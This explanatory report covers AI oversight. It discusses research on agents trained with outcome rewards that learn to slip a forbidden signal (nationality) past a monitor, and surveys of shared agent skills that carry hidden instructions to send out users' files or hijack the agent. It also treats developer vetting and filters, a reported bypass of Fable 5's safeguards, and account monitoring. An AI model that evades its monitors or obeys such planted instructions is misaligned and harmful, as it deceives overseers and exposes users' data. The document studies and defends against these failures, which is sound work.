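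Using observed outcomes to make up for an overseer's poor foresight can reward an agent for evading oversight. Farquhar and colleagues tried using outcomes in the loan setting by passing each summary to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the decision it made. The agent soon learned again to get nationality past the monitor, because the copy responded to the tone of the summary. Asking better forecasters can cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward, without mentioning that the overseer would object. The researchers think an overseer should often just predict how useful a step will be, without observing what the agent does next.

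A drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see, like the move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the models of early 2025, because people could usually catch and correct those models' tricks.

To estimate how useful a reusable skill will be, an overseer must also guess how it will be used. An overseer who has quick prototypes in mind may approve of tests that skip rare cases, a habit that would be dangerous in software for a medical device. None of the three experiments moved a trained agent to a different kind of task, so there is no evidence yet on whether approved habits remain good when the task changes.

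### Skills that agents share

Agents also use skills that somebody else wrote. A shared skill is usually a folder containing a SKILL.md file, which gives a name, a description and instructions. The folder sometimes also contains scripts that the agent can run. The agent reads the descriptions first and loads a skill's full instructions when a task seems to match. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one directory, skills.sh, listed over 90,000 skills in early 2026 and more than 1.55 million by September.

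The largest surveys have found defects in many skills, but they count very different kinds of defects. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 31,132 skills collected from two marketplaces in December 2025. They found at least one security weakness in 26.1% of the skills, and in 5.2% they found a severe pattern that they thought strongly suggested malicious intent. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 138,133 public skill files and found at least one defect in 91.8%. Most of these files broke a rule of the official format.

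The second figure includes the 44.3% of files that merely repeat the skill's name as a heading, so it doesn't mean that nine skills in ten fail. In 52.3% of files, the description left out when to use the skill, which is more serious because an agent may then never load it. Even this defect made only a modest difference in a test with a simple keyword search, which ranked the right skill first 88.5% of the time when the description was sound and 82.6% when it was defective.

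Confirmed malicious skills are much rarer than skills with suspicious code. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) screened 25,187 skills from one of the marketplaces that Liu and colleagues had used, and flagged 814 as suspicious. It then ran those 814 in a sealed environment and confirmed 21 as malicious, or 0.08% of all the skills screened. The true number could be higher, because the study didn't run the skills that passed the screening. Zhang and colleagues cite another survey that found 620 malicious skills among 150,108, about 0.4%.

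### Which defects show before the use is known?

Some features of a skill are defects whatever the task. A published skill should never contain a working password, and no honest use requires a hidden comment that tells the agent to send the user's files to an outside address and keep quiet about it. A checker can also compare a skill's stated behavior with what its scripts do. *SkillSpec* (2026) uses this kind of comparison and reports 763 manually confirmed defects in 239 skills, with 30 skills accounting for 41.7% of the defects.

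| Defect | What a check can establish without knowing the use |
|---|---|
| No statement of when to use the skill | The defect itself |
| A working password in the file | The defect itself |
| A script that doesn't do what the description promises | The defect itself, if the checker reads or runs the script |
| A hidden instruction to send data elsewhere | Usually the defect itself, unless the author has disguised it well |
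| A fixed file path or model name | That it is there, but not whether it will cause trouble on a user's computer |
| Access to passwords, or tools for attacking a network | That it is there, but not whether the user has a legitimate reason |
| A template that conflicts with the user's instructions | Nothing |
| A method that the agent can't carry out | Nothing |

Whether a skill is harmful can depend heavily on who uses it, as security tools show. Liu and colleagues' scanner flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, which have to do dangerous things to be useful. Four of its eight false alarms on a sample labelled by experts were legitimate security tools. ClawHub, a public registry, scans skills after publication with antivirus signatures and a language model, according to *SkillProbe* (2026). Zhang and colleagues examined 108 appeals against ClawHub's security warnings and found that 63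 concerned legitimate auditing skills that mentioned passwords or keys. An overseer who rejected every such skill would mostly deprive defenders of tools, since attackers can write their own.

A clean scan doesn't prove that a skill is safe either. In the hand-labelled sample, the scanner missed 11 of 63 vulnerable skills. Some of these assembled a web address from fragments, described a harmful action in innocent words, or became active only under certain conditions. Conversely, *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) argues that an inconsistency in a skill's text doesn't necessarily cause harm when an agent runs it.

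Automatic repair works best on the least dangerous defects. When Zhang and colleagues gave a small language model a list of each skill's defects, the model fixed 58.4% of them. It fixed none of the instructions that bypassed safety checks or tried to hijack the agent, although the sample contained few of those. Zhang and colleagues recommend blocking skills that contain such instructions until someone has reviewed the skills in context.

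### Does a sound skill help?

A skill can pass every check and still make an agent worse. Han and colleagues tested each of 98 public programming skills on ten tasks derived from the skill's own instructions. Four combinations of model and scaffold did every task once with the skill and once without it. The skills raised the average share of checks passed only from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm, and 92 had no detectable effect.

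At the usual 5% threshold, chance could produce up to about five significant results among 98 useless skills, so some of those six may be flukes. Two of them are convincing because the effect appeared in all four combinations. A skill for handling configuration files raised the average score from 60% to 77%, mainly by getting agents to use a standard library that they otherwise used only half the time. A skill for asynchronous programming, in which a program works on several things at once, lowered the score from 83% to 66%.

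One failure shows why inspecting the skill would not have been enough. A task required four files in a folder called "ci". The skill had a good template for this kind of file, but the template used a different folder. The agent put the files there and failed 14 of 16 checks, though it had passed all 16 without the skill. The template was correct for most projects, just not for this request. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) lists following a skill too rigidly and using it in the wrong context among the main reasons skills fail.

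A skill's usefulness depends on the agent as well as the task. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 87 tasks with three models in three scaffolds. The skills supplied with those tasks raised the average success rate for all nine combinations of model and scaffold, by 4.6 to 19.5 percentage points. But on 32 of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others.

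That count exaggerates the conflict, because each result rests on only three runs with the skill and three without. If an agent succeeded half the time at each task and the skill made no difference, nine such comparisons would still show at least one apparent gain and one apparent loss about 95% of the time. The records of individual runs are better evidence. On an exam-scheduling task, one agent succeeded in all three runs without help. With the skill, which recommended a demanding mathematical method, it ran out of time in all three. Another model succeeded every time with the same skill. In one of those runs, its solver stopped early and the model switched to a simpler method that the task allowed.

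Skills written for a known task also did better than ones found afterwards. On 23 tasks, Cheng and colleagues compared the skill supplied with the task with the most relevant one from public marketplaces. The supplied skills changed the success rates of three agents by +13, +16 and +1 points, and the marketplace skills by +6, +12 and −3. But in *SkillsBench* (2026), agents that wrote their own skills before starting a task scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills, while expert-selected skills raised their scores by 18 to 25 points.

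A skill's relevance to a task's topic is a weak guide to its usefulness. For a task that involved cleaning up laboratory results, the top-ranked marketplace skill could convert medical units only if the agent already knew which units the data used, and working that out was part of the task. Cheng and colleagues therefore split each task into basic operations and had a language model judge how well each skill supported them. A skill gets 1 for each operation it fully supports, 0.5 for partial support and −1 for a conflict with the task's rules, and its score is the average across all operations. If a task has five operations and a skill fully supports three, partly supports one and conflicts with the rules on one, it scores $(3 + 0.5 - 1)/5 = 0.5$.

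A publisher could list a skill's operations in advance, but nobody can calculate the score until there is a task to compare them with. Choosing the skill with the highest score instead of the most relevant one raised success rates by 4 to 6 percentage points, which is only three or four more successes for each agent over 69 runs.

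## Should a capability be judged at release, at use, or at both?

Safety specialists have split over whether to judge a capability before its release or once its use is known. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two traditions. Safety engineers usually work "downstream", for example by assessing a self-driving car against the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet. Researchers who study the most advanced general models mostly work "upstream", asking whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever product it ends up in.

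### The case for judging at release

Rules that sort AI by its application can miss dangers that come from the underlying model. Shevlane and colleagues made this point about a draft of the EU's AI Act, which listed high-risk applications. Suppose a company builds a homework tutor on a model that can write exploits. A reviewer assessing it as a teaching product would see no reason to test for hacking, but a pupil who gets past the tutor's instructions could use it to write exploits.

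Release is the only point at which one decision covers every user of a model. Nobody reviews most of what those users do afterward. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it can't take them back.

Some dangers don't depend on the user's purpose. Shevlane and colleagues worry about models that pursue aims their makers didn't intend, and warn that even a small, restricted deployment of a sufficiently capable one could pose an extreme risk. Checking who the users are would not prevent this. They recommend testing such models at regular intervals during training, and perhaps before the developer's own staff start using them.

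Shevlane and colleagues make this case only for extreme risks. They leave out harm that depends heavily on how AI interacts with society and the economy, because tests of a model reveal little about it. They also leave out harm from models that are bad at an important job.

### The case for judging at use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe makes sense only in a specified context. Their clearest example is phishing, the use of emails to trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text of such an email can be ordinary, such as a request that a colleague check a document before a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

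Their other examples are similar. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology. A propagandist can have a model summarise true stories accurately and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to put most defences where attackers use a model's output, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

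They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that exception because a model cannot detect whether the person pictured agreed. They still think developers can reasonably refuse all requests for nudes, but not all requests for emails.

That concession weakens their general claim, because it means an overseer can sometimes make a sound judgment without the context. If each good use gains 1 and each bad use loses 50, refusing a whole class of requests makes sense once more than about 2% of them are bad. The share of bad requests could plausibly be higher than that for nudes, but it is surely much lower for emails.

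In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. Two years later, partners using Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Although Mythos Preview is not an open model, these findings show that such a judgment can become outdated within two years. People learned of the change by testing models.

Narayanan and Kapoor also favour such tests before release, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead the tests, because a developer that found its model could be used for hacking, and couldn't prevent it, would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing such a model. They differ from Shevlane and colleagues on how to respond to a bad result. Shevlane and colleagues think it may justify restricting or cancelling the release, while Narayanan and Kapoor would usually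 improve defences elsewhere.

Grill, in *Constructing Capabilities*, treats even a capability as something that people and tools accomplish together in a particular situation. Some users found, for example, that promising a chatbot a tip improved its answers. On this view, a test at release partly measures the tester's skill at eliciting good performance. That concern is fair, but an overseer can still give two models to the same testers and learn which one adds more to what they can do.

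Where a model is deployed also affects how it handles harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better on claude.ai, the company's chat service, where the system prompt (standing instructions for every conversation) covers safety.

### Who should do which part?

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues proposed assessing a model's capabilities first, then how people interact with it, then its wider effects. For the question about losing weight without a gym, evaluators would first check whether the advice is accurate, then look at what a teenager recovering from anorexia does with it, and finally at whether eating disorders become more common where many people use the model.

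*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or its deployment. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open which measures belong where. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a legal principle that might help decide, the "least cost avoider", which puts a duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For an ability to write exploits, that is probably the developer, who can test it once for everyone. For advice to vulnerable clients, it is more likely the company that knows the clients.

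The division of judgment between release and use should also depend on how much control the overseer keeps. A developer that hosts its model can change the filters, suspend accounts or withdraw the model, so its verdict at release can be provisional. Publishing the weights gives up most of these options, so the verdict then has to allow for everything users might do later.

### Two sets of duties in the EU

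The EU's AI Act combines judgment at release with judgment at use. It regulates AI systems largely by their intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system for screening job applicants counts as high-risk, while one that recommends films does not.

Because general-purpose models have no single intended purpose, the EU AI Act gives their providers separate duties. Providers must give companies that build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. If one of those companies repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use, it becomes responsible as the provider of that high-risk system. The Act exempts many open-source models from the documentation duty, unless they pose what it calls systemic risk.

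Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them. According to *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper by Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), the EU's AI Office can also run evaluations itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also demand information, request safety measures, have a model removed from the market and, in extreme cases, impose fines.

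The duties for providers of new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the power to fine them since August 2026. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally also due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

Paskov and colleagues doubt that existing evaluations are reliable enough for this legal use. They cite Meta's tests of how readily Llama 3, its open-weight model, complied with harmful requests. The results were a poor guide to the real risk because anyone could cheaply remove the model's safeguards with further training. They recommend that evaluators document how test conditions differ from real ones. An integrator could use this documentation in much the same way as a supplier's assumptions of use.

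The weak point of the rules for systems is that they rely on the provider to declare the intended purpose. This works for an honest company that sells a hiring tool, but a criminal who uses a general chatbot declares nothing. Protection against that misuse then depends on model-level duties and any checks the developer makes on its users.

### Access that depends on the user

Anthropic makes such checks for the model it released in November as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable's filters block exploit writing, penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and most biology research. Two older models answer the blocked requests instead, Opus 4.8 for security and Opus 5 for biology.

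Since October, approved security work with Mythos and other models has had three levels of access, introduced in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Default limit on users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | None | Two days |
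| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals must show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team applicants need evidence of skill or standing, such as a professional accreditation, and must confirm that they carry out background checks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest level. Anthropic bans some activities at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, and can withdraw access at any time.

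These checks reveal more about identity and competence than about intentions. Applicants describe their own work, and a certificate in offensive security shows that someone is good at breaking into systems. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 applicants are attackers, and that vetting turns away 90% of the attackers and 10% of the honest applicants. One attacker and 8,991 honest users get in. If each honest user gains one unit of benefit, the programme is worthwhile as long as the attacker does less than 8,991 units of harm. Without vetting, all 10 attackers would get in, and the limit would be an average of 999 units each.

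Persistent attackers would do better than this because Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. Reviewers who compare applications should notice many of these attackers, though.

The filters also depend on the vetting, because approval switches off some of them. A user who lies successfully about their purpose therefore gets past the vetting and faces weaker filters. This lets more attackers past both barriers than the 4% that would get through if each independently stopped 80%.

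Restricted access failed in a simpler way in April. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) reported that they managed this partly because one of them was a third-party contractor. Better judgment of partners' purposes would not have stopped people who weren't partners. The current rules address some of these routes, for example by requiring Red Team applicants to use devices that their organisation controls. There seems to be no independent evidence on how often vetting admits the wrong people, so the 90% in the example could be far too generous.

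#### Guessing the purpose or limiting it

A developer can also look for signs of the user's purpose in the request. According to Anthropic, the safeguards on Opus 5 let users search for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually sell software. Defenders generally have their own source code, while an outsider may have only the compiled version. But anyone can read open-source code, and defenders who analyse malware often have only the compiled program.

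Another option is to give people results without giving them access to the model. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they can't use the scan to ask for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only specific outputs.

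This solves much of the original problem, because the product allows only one kind of use and the developer no longer has to guess what people will use the model for. However, a detailed report on a flaw would also help an attacker who had obtained somebody else's code. A fixed product also gives up the flexibility that makes a general model valuable.

### Testing again after release

Shortly before it released Fable 5 in June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had not yet developed strong enough safeguards against misuse of the model's security skills, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It added that making such safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. Fable 5 launched with deliberately imprecise filters that blocked many requests that were probably harmless, and an Anthropic manager acknowledged to Axios that this would turn away some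 legitimate security work.

The decision to release Fable 5 stood for three days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code demonstrating an exploit. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

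When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. The bypass was real, but it apparently gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. This is the company's own account, though US government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extremely strong. The episode suggests that a re-test, like the original test, needs a comparison model to show whether a broken safeguard exposes anything new.

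Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of stopping more harmless coding requests. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
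- how easily other people can learn about it

Any score on this scale can go out of date. A bypass known only to its discoverer becomes more serious when somebody posts it online, and less serious when a freely available model offers the same help. Somebody therefore has to keep checking for changes like these.

Later evidence can also justify looser rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still blocking fields such as virology and toxicology. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as before, but the fall in blocks can't confirm this, because a filter that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests. An outside overseer would need to know what share of harmful requests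 gets through.

#### Watching accounts

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to identify malicious users afterwards than to build safety into the model. By then, an account may have made hundreds of requests, and a later attack can reveal their purpose. Suppose that 20% of an attacker's requests look suspicious, compared with 5% of an honest user's. A monitor that judges one request at a time can't reliably tell the two apart. One that flags accounts with at least 12 suspicious requests out of 100 would catch about 99% of attackers and wrongly flag only about 0.4% of honest users.

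If 100 of a million accounts belong to attackers, that 0.4% means the monitor would flag about 4,000 honest users along with 99 attackers, so someone would have to review the cases before suspending anyone. Attackers can also spread their requests over many accounts. Monitoring often catches misuse only after the model has helped, which may be acceptable for spam but not for a biological weapon.

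In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers published too little to show how well monitoring worked. The main exception was Microsoft and OpenAI's account of how they had disrupted hacking groups. Most public evidence still comes from companies describing their own systems.

Monitoring requires access to people's conversations, which some customers don't want a developer to keep. Anthropic requires most participants in its security programme to accept data retention. For business customers, it is introducing automated monitoring that runs in the customer's own cloud, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*.

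### Inexperienced integrators and divided tasks

Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, a small firm that builds a chatbot for teenagers may have no engineers who can check a supplier's assumptions. The documents it receives under the AI Act would then do little good. The firm may also leave out the safety instructions that improved Mythos 5.1's behaviour on claude.ai. The least-cost principle fails here because the firm knows its users best but lacks the skill to protect them. The developer could supply tested instructions for common audiences that stay in place unless an integrator deliberately removes them.

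Anthropic goes further for security products. A company in its programme needs separate approval for every service it offers to customers, and so far Anthropic doesn't accept products that let customers prompt the model freely. These rules protect the public from an integrator's mistakes and are practical for a limited number of specialist companies, but it would be very hard to apply them to every product that uses a general model.

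Uses that emerge only when capabilities are combined are even harder to judge. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities together. Suppose a harmful project has two difficult steps. One model can do both but refuses the second, while a weaker model without safeguards can do only the second. Testing either model alone would suggest that the user can't finish the project, but someone with access to both can. Reviewing individual requests doesn't help either if the first step looks innocent.

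Testers can partly deal with this by giving people several models at once, as the laboratory trial with novices did. After release, companies would have to share what they observe. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant patterns of misuse, and if its competitors did the same, an official could connect two suspicious accounts at different companies. But no company would have a record of the steps an attacker completed with an open-weight model on a private computer.
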